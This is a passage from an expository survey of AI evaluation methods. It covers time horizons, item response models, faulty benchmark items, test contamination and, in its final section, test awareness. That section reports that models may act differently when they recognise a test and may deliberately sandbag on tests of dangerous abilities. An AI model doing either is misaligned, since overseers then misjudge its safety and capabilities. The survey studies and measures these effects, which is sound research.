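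METR's method differs from the Rasch model mainly in that it fixes the task difficulties in advance. It estimates only the horizon and the slope from the system's results, so adding other systems does not change the difficulties. However, METR has to assume that human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. But labelling 500 photographs takes a person hours while requiring little skill at any one moment, and a system that does it perfectly may be unable to spot the flaw in a short proof, which may take an expert five minutes.

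Human times are also expensive to collect, and they are scarcest for long tasks. In January 2026, only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. If people needed only half the estimated time for those tasks, the reported horizon of a system in that range could be up to twice as high as it should be. This problem is separate from the disagreement over how to count cheating, which is why METR's horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much.

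### Converting answers into human time

BRIDGE estimates how long tasks take people without timing people on every new benchmark. Liu and colleagues combined results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks in one table and estimated each task's difficulty with an item response model that includes discrimination. For METR's tasks, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, so if a task of difficulty 0 takes 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 2 takes about 51.

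This line converts the difficulty of any other task in the table into an estimate in minutes. Liu and colleagues checked the estimates on Cybench, a set of competition hacking challenges with recorded human solution times. For 92.3% of the tasks they used, the estimate was between half and twice the recorded time. They left out tasks that no model solved, because answers alone cannot show how far such a task is beyond the models' abilities.

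They also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the human times from the task descriptions. Both models put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took. Counting how many models solved each task gave estimates that were much too low, because the count ignores how able those models were. On this benchmark, applying a statistical model to the answers gave better estimates than reading the task. The comparison is not quite even, though, because BRIDGE used results from the same tasks whose times it estimated, while the AI models saw only descriptions.

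Liu and colleagues also used BRIDGE to estimate how fast time horizons grow. For leading models up to 2025, they found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven, and described this as independent validation. It is only partly independent, because the conversion into minutes relies on METR's tasks and human times, including any errors in them. They also found the difficulties robust to missing data, with a rank correlation above 0.97 between the original estimates and those made after deleting half of the responses at random. But random deletion leaves the mix of models much the same, so this test does not show whether the difficulties would stay similar with a different mix.

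### Where human and AI difficulty part ways

The close match with human time seems to conflict with Kordi and colleagues' results. They compared their Rasch difficulties with several measures people use as signs of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative.

| Dataset | Sign of difficulty | Rank correlation with Rasch difficulty |
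|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

Kordi and colleagues conclude that different things are difficult for language models and for people. That may be true, but part of the contrast with BRIDGE probably comes from the measures. The length of an answer is a crude sign of difficulty even for people, and Kordi and colleagues found that the human measures did not consistently agree. METR's tasks also range from single steps on a computer to research projects that take many hours, and almost any sensible measure will separate those extremes. Within a set of school science questions that each take a minute or two, small differences between people and AI systems have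 a much larger effect on the difficulty ranking.

The time humans take on a task is therefore a reasonable guide to its difficulty when tasks differ greatly in length, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar questions a system will get wrong. The answers of other AI systems are better evidence of that.

The same experiment also tested whether learning at one level of difficulty carries over to another. Kordi and colleagues trained each of seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one of the ten difficulty groups and tested it on the others. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training items. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before training. A developer who trains a model on easy problems and sees better scores on them therefore has little reason to expect the same improvement on hard ones. To detect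 this, a test needs items across the whole range of difficulty, and its results need to be broken down by difficulty instead of averaged into a single score.

### Linking several abilities to one result

A measurement layout is a statistical model in which evaluators specify how a task's features and a system's abilities combine to produce success or failure. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts for tasks that need several abilities at once.

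Suppose an agent in a simulated room fails to reach a reward behind a wall. It may navigate badly, have a poor memory, or lack object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. If the same agent does well in complicated rooms where the reward stays visible, and on other tasks that need memory, the most likely weakness is object permanence. A measurement layout makes this kind of inference with probabilities. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and uses Bayes' rule to narrow them as results come in.

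Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 simple tasks. The task features were the reward's size, distance and position. The layout included two abilities (vision and navigation), a possible preference for left or right, and a term for unexplained noise. It multiplied the chances of success for the two abilities, because an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from navigating well. An agent with a 90% chance of seeing the reward and a 40% chance of reaching it would succeed about 36% of the time, before noise. In repeated tests on held-out tasks, the layout predicted success better than an agent's average score did, for agents that succeeded 20% to 70% of the time.

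Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers ran a second test with agents whose abilities were known. One team set the abilities of 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. Another team, which had not seen the settings, used a measurement layout to infer them and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The method was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise able agent.

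The mistakes show how important it is to choose the right features. One artificial agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the second team wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other object permanence tasks. The layout also failed to detect agents that imitated object permanence with a simple trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

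Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, in which AI agents interact in 51 scenarios. The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demanded, such as following a convention or returning a favour. To calculate an entry's expected score in a scenario, the layout multiplies one number for each possible demand. If the demand is present, the number is the probability that the entry has the matching ability, and if it is absent, the number is a "base chance". For example, if a scenario makes two of seven possible demands, the entry's probabilities of having the matching abilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and the base chance is 0.95, then the expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 31% of the range.

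The highest-scoring entries tended to have high base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that did not call for cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The contest ranking was meant to reward cooperation, but it partly rewarded success in scenarios where cooperation was not needed.

These profiles depend partly on behaviour, because the contestants' results determined which of the human-written labels counted. The organisers defined 16 demands, and Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicates and kept only those that were associated with lower scores among the top entries, which left seven. For several entries, neither the layout nor the machine-learning methods the researchers compared it with predicted scores well. Each scenario supplied up to 16 average scores, and the researchers split these averages, not the scenarios,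 into training and test data. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of how an entry would do in a scenario it had never encountered.

### Predicting difficulty before running any agent

Agents can take hours to attempt a long task, so it would help to know which new tasks are hard before running agents on them. In August 2026, Krsteski and Meyer tested how well difficulty can be predicted in advance, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, web navigation and office work. They tried to predict each task's Rasch difficulty, based on earlier agents' results, after adjusting it to be relative to other tasks in the same benchmark.

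To get clues from a new task, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the description and write out its reasoning. They then gave that text to smaller language models and measured how uncertain those models were about each next word. The measure is called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to the word or part of a word *v*. If the model is certain what comes next, *H* is zero. The more evenly it spreads its probability over many possibilities, the higher *H* is. The fullest version of the method also used the structure of the task, information about its benchmark and a numerical summary of Claude's text.

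| Information about the task | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Numerical summary of Claude's text | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything together | 0.40 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.40 is enough to help the designers of an existing benchmark choose among new tasks, but 0.23 leaves most of the order of difficulty unexplained. Krsteski and Meyer also compared four statistical methods for predicting difficulty. The best method identified the harder of two tasks from a new benchmark about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

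These results can't be compared directly with ADeLe's discrimination of 0.75 on new benchmarks, which looks much better, because the two figures measure different things. Krsteski and Meyer show how misleading such comparisons can be. In their data, the true Rasch difficulties gave a discrimination of 0.94. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave 0.72, because successful attempts tend to come from stronger agents, whatever the task. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.81, although this cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

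ADeLe avoids the problem with stronger agents, because Zhou and colleagues calculated discrimination separately for each model. But they pooled items from benchmarks of very different difficulty, so some of the 0.75 may come from recognising that a whole benchmark is easy or hard. Recognising this helps when deciding whether to give a system a new kind of work, but choosing between two tasks of the same kind requires telling easy items from hard ones within a benchmark, which is harder.

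Krsteski and Meyer's method predicts a new task's difficulty without any agent attempting it, but it still uses AI behaviour. The target difficulties come from earlier agents' successes and failures, and the clues come from Claude and the smaller models. For most evaluated systems, the predicted difficulty therefore depends on other systems' behaviour but not their own. If the evaluated system is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prediction also depends on what it wrote about the task.

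## Finding faulty questions, by inspection and from answers

Difficulty estimates based on systems' answers do not distinguish a hard question from a faulty one. If the answer key has the wrong letter, able systems fail the question, and a Rasch model gives it a high difficulty. People can find such faults by inspecting the question and working out the answer independently, or by searching the response data for questions on which able systems do badly.

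In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and defective scoring. They found all three in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Fault | Example from GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | Four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300. The total is $2,180, but the key gives $2,280 |
| Ambiguous question | Ezra reads twice as many books as Ahmed in an hour, then reads 150 more. The question leaves open whether Ahmed also carries on reading |
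| Defective scoring | The correct answer is $7. The scoring program accepted "$7" and marked "$7.00" wrong |

### Working out the answers again

The most direct check is for a reviewer to solve each item without seeing the key and then compare their answer with it. If the two differ, a second reviewer decides whether the key or the first reviewer is wrong. This check doesn't involve running an AI system, so its result doesn't depend on the evaluated system's behaviour.

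Reading a question and its key will not reveal every fault. The $7 question has a sound text and a correct key, but the scoring program rejects "$7.00" as an answer. Reviewers can catch this fault without testing a model by running the scoring program on a few invented responses that it should accept.

Inspection uncovered faults in many of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It planned a full human review before publishing new scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

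Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Most were not signs of careless mathematics, but a single slip is enough to spoil a problem scored on one exact answer. On the new version, scores rose for all the models, while their ranking stayed similar. The old scores therefore understated what the models could do, but were reasonably good for comparing them.

A model that helps correct the answer key and later takes the test may have changed a correct answer to match its own mistake, which is a good reason to have people check each change.

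The type of fault determines whether evaluators can reuse the answers they have already collected. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). One problem had a faulty scoring program, but the models' answers were still valid evidence, so Epoch AI rescored them, and five model configurations gained a point. The other problem was misstated. Rescoring could not show how the models would have answered the intended question, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two configurations solved it. Each problem counted for about two percentage points, because the private Tier 4 set then had 48 problems.

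Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which records these repairs, also mentions a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

### Finding suspicious items in the response data

Response data can direct reviewers to the items most worth inspecting. On a sound item, systems that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than systems that do badly. The item-rest correlation measures this:

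$$r_i = \frac{\sum_s (x_{si}-\bar{x}_i)(R_{si}-\bar{R}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (x_{si}-\bar{x}_i)^2\,\sum_s (R_{si}-\bar{R}_i)^2}}$$

Here *x* is 1 if system *s* got item *i* right and 0 if not, *R* is the system's score on all the other items, and a bar marks an average over systems. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Analysts leave the item out of *R* because otherwise it would be partly correlated with itself.

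Suppose the chemistry test asks what the bubbles in boiling water contain. The correct answer is water vapour, but the answer key gives a common misconception, hydrogen and oxygen. The table compares this question with a sound one about diluting a solution. For simplicity, the score on the rest of the test leaves out both questions.

| Model | Score on the other 198 items | Dilution question | Boiling-water question |
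|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 160 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the rest | | 0.87 | −0.43 |

Models A, B and C answer the chemistry correctly but lose the mark, while D and E get the mark for an answer that reflects the misconception. F picks a different wrong option.

Truong and colleagues prove that an item's correlation with the total score should be positive under the common assumption that a system's total score contains everything the test can show about its ability. The Rasch model then applies, so systems that are more likely to solve one item are also more likely to solve the others. Under this assumption, an item can correlate negatively with the total only by chance.

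A negative correlation therefore means that the item is faulty, the assumption is wrong or the result is due to chance. With only six models, an item unrelated to ability would typically have a correlation about 0.45 away from zero, so chance could easily explain the −0.43 in the table. With 80 models, the typical distance falls to about 0.11.

The assumption can fail even when every item is sound. If most of the chemistry test involves calculation, and some models are good at recall but poor at calculation, a sound recall question can have a negative correlation. A question with a correct key can also have one if the strongest models share a misconception. Deleting every item with a negative correlation would then remove the questions that expose the strong models' weaknesses, so somebody still has to read each item before deleting it.

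Question format also affects the correlation. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history knowledge, the average correlation was 0.61 for single-answer multiple-choice questions and 0.25 for true/false questions, probably because true/false guesses are right half the time. A fixed cut-off would flag many sound true/false questions.

Some faults don't show up in the correlations. An item has no correlation with anything if every system gets it right, as every model did on 40 of *EduArt*'s 871 items, or if every system gets it wrong. If every model correctly answered $2,180 to the question about the four girls, all of them would be marked wrong, and the faulty key would not produce a negative correlation. Reviewers can only check such items separately.

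### How often experts confirm the flags

Truong and colleagues tested the approach on nine benchmarks, using published results from 40 to 91 models on each. They used a related statistic, the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the abilities behind two right-or-wrong items are related. They averaged each item's correlations with all the others and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed a Thai examination, a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment reviewed two mathematics sets, and one of the original authors reviewed the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For the remaining, mostly factual questions, they consulted public sources such as Wikipedia.

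In the best case among nine benchmarks, reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). No other benchmark had a higher rate, so 84% is too high an expectation for a new test.

Nor does a hit rate mean much without knowing how many faults a random selection would contain. When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, they judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because of defective scoring. On a test like that, a reviewer picking items blindly would be right 30% of the time. (Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review these questions, with the key and some sample responses, and found that 98% of the faults it reported were real.)

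The method works best with many models that differ from one another. On GSM8K, the hit rate rose with both the number of models and the number of organisations that had built them. As with panels of AI judges, adding a model similar to those already included provides little new information. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which few teams could afford to run themselves.

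Even then, the statistics miss some faulty questions. An earlier revision of GSM8K had labelled 88 of 997 questions as wrong or ambiguous, and none of the statistics that Truong and colleagues tried found all 88. But by checking flagged questions, their reviewer found 16 faulty ones that the earlier revision had missed. When most models score close to 100%, even this few faulty questions can change their ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after the earlier revision.

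### Two audits of coding tests

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified runs tests on each fix that a model submits. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is gone. Others check that the fix has not broken anything else. The model is not given either kind, and its fix must pass all of them to solve the problem. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems before the benchmark came out in 2024.

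OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which response data decided what people inspected. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and took the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

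| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, for instance, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if it calls the function something else. Another problem comes from a code change that dealt with three issues, and its description covers only one of them although the tests cover all three.

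OpenAI chose the audited problems because o3 had failed them, and a problem with unfair tests is especially likely to be failed, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, or 16%. The true rate could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Even if a model consistently passes a problem's tests, this shows only that the tests accept at least one solution, not that they reject bad ones.

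At the time, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249, or 34.1%.

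The engineers judged each task from its description, tests and a reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis or the models' transcripts. This order matters because a reviewer who has just watched several models fail may be too ready to blame the task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both percentages leave out any faults the filter missed.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because a faulty test makes its models' failures look less like weaknesses. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figure of 30% is higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too lax, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers classed this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's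 two figures fall to about 25% and 23%, close to the top of the post's range.

### Why checking only failures misleads

A system can pass faulty items, as the scores on SWE-bench Pro show. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers listed lax tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks that had a different main fault.

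A system that solves a faulty question may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have already known from training. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

An audit of only the failed items misses every faulty item that the system passed, which biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose 20 of the 200 chemistry items are faulty. The system scored 150, including 4 faulty items where its answer happened to match the faulty key, so it got 146 of the 180 sound items right.

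| Correction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| Remove all 20 faulty items | 146 / 180 | 81.1% |
| Remove only the 16 faulty items that the system failed | 150 / 184 | 81.5% |
| Count those 16 as correct | 166 / 200 | 83.0% |

The second row is the fairest estimate of the system's knowledge. The third is only slightly too high because the system matched few of the faulty keys. If it had matched 12, the score on sound items would be 76.7%, while the audit of failures would give 78.1%. The last row relies on the untested assumption that the system would have answered sound versions of all 16 items correctly.

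Checking only a system's failures can never lower its score, because each fault that reviewers find either removes a failure or turns it into a success. It also favours that system over others. If reviewers check only the items that one chemistry model failed, another model's failures on different faulty items still count against it. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because selecting questions that certain models failed made those models look worse.

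The remedy is to inspect a random sample of the passed items as well. Suppose engineers checked 60 of the 362 SWE-bench Verified problems outside the audit and found no faults. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 362, or 18 problems, were faulty. The total number of faulty problems would then be between 82 and about 100, or 16% to 20% of the benchmark.

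### Whether to publish the response data

Nobody can calculate an item-rest correlation from a leaderboard that gives only overall scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, and each response with its score. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

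One result from the archive shows how such data can reveal a problem that a reviewer reading the questions one at a time would probably never notice. bAbI Task 15 is a set of simple puzzles meant to test deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the correct answers. Puzzles with the answer "wolf" formed one group, "sheep" another, and "mouse" and "cat" a third. The scores thus partly reflected each model's tendency to name a particular animal, even though each puzzle is sound when read alone.

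The main objection to publishing items is that they become more likely to end up in training data. Even without an answer key, a list of multiple-choice responses marked right or wrong reveals the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out known items more easily, and that outsiders can use the data to check for leaks. The first reply depends on developers being willing to filter. The paper also suggests withholding some items, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay, all of which depend less on that willingness.

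Keeping questions secret also makes faults harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which protects the rest from leaking but prevents most outsiders from checking them. As a result, 147 problems went uncorrected until Epoch AI ran its own audit.

A partial compromise is to withhold the questions but publish the table of ones and zeros, which is enough to calculate the correlations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* provides such a table for 180 systems and 21,905 items, although the benchmarks it covers are already widely available. If a test were secret, an outsider could use its table to find that item 57 has a negative correlation, but would have to ask someone with access to the question whether the answer key is wrong.

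## How leaked tests and test awareness undermine the evidence

Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath secret because models trained after a question is published may answer it correctly from memory instead of solving it. Test awareness is a separate problem, since a model that has never seen the questions may still recognise that it is taking a test, and may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

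### From a published question to a higher score

Suppose the chemistry team puts its 200 questions and answers on a website. A web crawler copies them, and a developer includes the copy in the training data for its next model. Training then makes that model more likely to produce those answers. Publication does not affect models that had already finished training.

If the new model could solve a share *p* of the questions without the leak, and recalls the answers to a share *m* of the rest, its expected score (ignoring lucky guesses) is

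$$p + m(1-p)$$

With *p* at 60% and *m* at 50%, the model scores 80%. A stronger model that could solve 90% without the leak, and recalls half of the rest, scores 95%. The leak adds 20 points to the weaker model's score and only 5 to the stronger one's, so it halves the gap between them. A strong model can therefore gain very little from memorised questions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately contaminated a model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples, and another on about 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of every item in six benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% and the contaminated copy 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, the clean copy scored 21.7% and the contaminated copy 40.0%, so the contaminated copy still failed most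 of the problems it had trained on. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake the effect of contamination for the effect of more training.

Contamination can come from more than exact copies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution templates, descriptions of the benchmark and repeated public discussion of it, and notes that each may affect scores differently. Bean and colleagues describe how even developers acting in good faith, with no leaked text, can gradually fit their methods to a popular benchmark by keeping the techniques that raise scores on it.

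### Searching the training data

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for identical runs of several words (n-grams). The search doesn't involve running the model, so its result, like a figure for training compute, does not depend on the evaluated system's behaviour. But it requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

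The search also misses rewordings. If the test includes "How many grams of sodium chloride do you need for two litres of this solution?" and the training data includes a question about what mass of table salt to dissolve, the two questions share almost no runs of words. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), an n-gram search can miss paraphrases that still inflate scores.

A match does not prove the score is too high, either. *Excess Separability* distinguishes memorisation, where a model has stored an item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. Earlier experiments showed that a model can memorise items without exploiting them. If the chemistry model could already solve a leaked question, the leak adds nothing to its score on that question.

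Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can also test whether it has memorised the order of the questions. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. This method can detect a copied file without access to the training data, but it cannot detect paraphrases or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

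### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

Outsiders can also run a model on the published items and on new ones it cannot have seen. A lower score on the new items suggests contamination, but only if the two sets are equally hard.

The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of problems that imitates GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. A quality audit reduced the number to 1,375, and the team then cut it to 1,205 to match the size of the answers in GSM8K.

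The team checked the difficulty of the new problems in several ways:

- Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two older language models, trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both sets.

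GSM1k's new problems were, if anything, slightly easier than GSM8K's, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain lower scores. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the drop was most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. A contaminated model can still be capable, as Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

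The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and they doubt that the company filtered the data for that model alone. Strong models could also gain little from a leak, as the formula above shows. The similar scores are therefore good evidence that these models could do grade-school mathematics, but weak evidence that they had never seen GSM8K.

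Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined whether contamination changes how models rank. They used published results from 47 models on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, each in three versions: the original items, paraphrases and newly written equivalents. They also used results from Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, to check whether the comparison detected known contamination.

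| What the Llama 2 models had trained on | Extra advantage on the original wording over the paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Legitimate training examples only | −1.2 points |
| Original test items | +18.7 points |
| Paraphrased test items | −9.1 points |

The advantage in the table is relative to a clean version of the same model, because paraphrasing can make an item harder. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, so without this correction they would have looked heavily contaminated. In the last row, models that had memorised the paraphrases looked clean, and Xiao and Cheng could detect them only by comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on the newly written items.

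The 47 public models ranked almost the same on paraphrased items as on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could have detected a larger change, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination usually inflates scores without changing the order of the models.

The conclusion about order is well supported for these models, but most of them date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and newer models may differ more in their training data. The evidence that the public models' scores are inflated is weaker, because a comparison between models would not reveal a leak that raised every score, including the clean baseline's, by the same amount.

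### When the answer is already public

Rewording a test question does not help much if the fact behind it has been public for years. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) investigated this problem in life-science tests that give an AI agent evidence about a gene, drug or disease and ask it to draw a conclusion. They replaced the names with meaningless codes and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The more an agent relies on what it already knows about the name rather than on the supplied evidence, the more its performance should drop.

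The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on four published sets of tasks.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Score with names | Score without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biological sequences | The sequences themselves | 95.2% | 100% |
| Database questions | A name to look up | 62.9% | 17.1% |
| Finding genes from a screening experiment | A written research context | 66.0% | 12.0% |
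| Finding the gene that causes a trait | A name and a list of candidates | 74.2% | 8.2% |

Guessing would give 9.3% on the last task, so hiding the name removed the model's entire advantage over guessing. This isn't surprising, because almost nothing else in the prompt could identify the right gene. For the same reason, the 74.2% cannot show that the model reasons well from evidence, though it may reflect real knowledge of genetics.

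Brilli and Georgila also varied the amount of evidence on another question set, LitQA2. Given the full supporting passage from a scientific paper, the model answered 99.0% of 96 questions correctly whether or not it saw the names. When they removed everything from the passage except the names, it scored 53.1%, and this fell to 39.6% when they hid the names too. The names therefore affected the score only when the prompt lacked the evidence needed to answer.

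A third experiment suggests that the model had sometimes memorised the recorded outcome. Brilli and Georgila asked it to predict whether drug programmes for 286 pairs of genes and diseases had advanced beyond the second phase of clinical trials. It was right 78.3% of the time when given the names and a file of genetic evidence, 53.1% with the names hidden, and 83.6% with the names but no file. Always choosing the more common outcome would have been right 52.1% of the time. When they asked the model to recall the outcome instead of predicting it, its answers agreed with its predictions 93.7% of the time. It could also roughly recall how many programmes the source database listed for each pair, which nobody could work out from the biology.

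Hiding a name removes useful biological context as well as access to a remembered result, so the 25-point drop is an upper limit on the effect of recognition. Brilli and Georgila tested only two models, both from the same family. Their method is most useful for checking what a particular test measures, and it doesn't show how common the problem is across life-science benchmarks.

### How evaluators measure test awareness

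Suppose the agent that orders laboratory supplies notices that a supplier's web page is fake and becomes more careful. It might be less careful with a real supplier, so the test would make it look safer than it is.

Test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it treats the request as hypothetical. A model could also deliberately do badly, or "sandbag", on a test of dangerous abilities. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as a reason for caution about both strong and weak results.

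One way to measure test awareness is to ask the model. In a 2025 study by the research programme MATS and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, models judged whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. But the models guessed "test" too often, and sometimes the question itself made them suspicious. This method therefore measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may do so less often unprompted.

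Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which researchers call verbalised awareness. They can also use a probe, a simple program trained to detect signs of awareness in the model's internal states. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the two methods on six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In every model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But an AI judge found even weak signs of awareness in no more than 6.1% of any model's responses. The two methods also hardly agreed on which prompts produced signs of awareness.

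The models may have recognised tests without mentioning them, or the probe may have responded to differences in topic or style, since benchmark questions rarely read like ordinary conversations. The results are consistent with either explanation, so a low rate of verbalised awareness is not good evidence that a model believes it is in real use.

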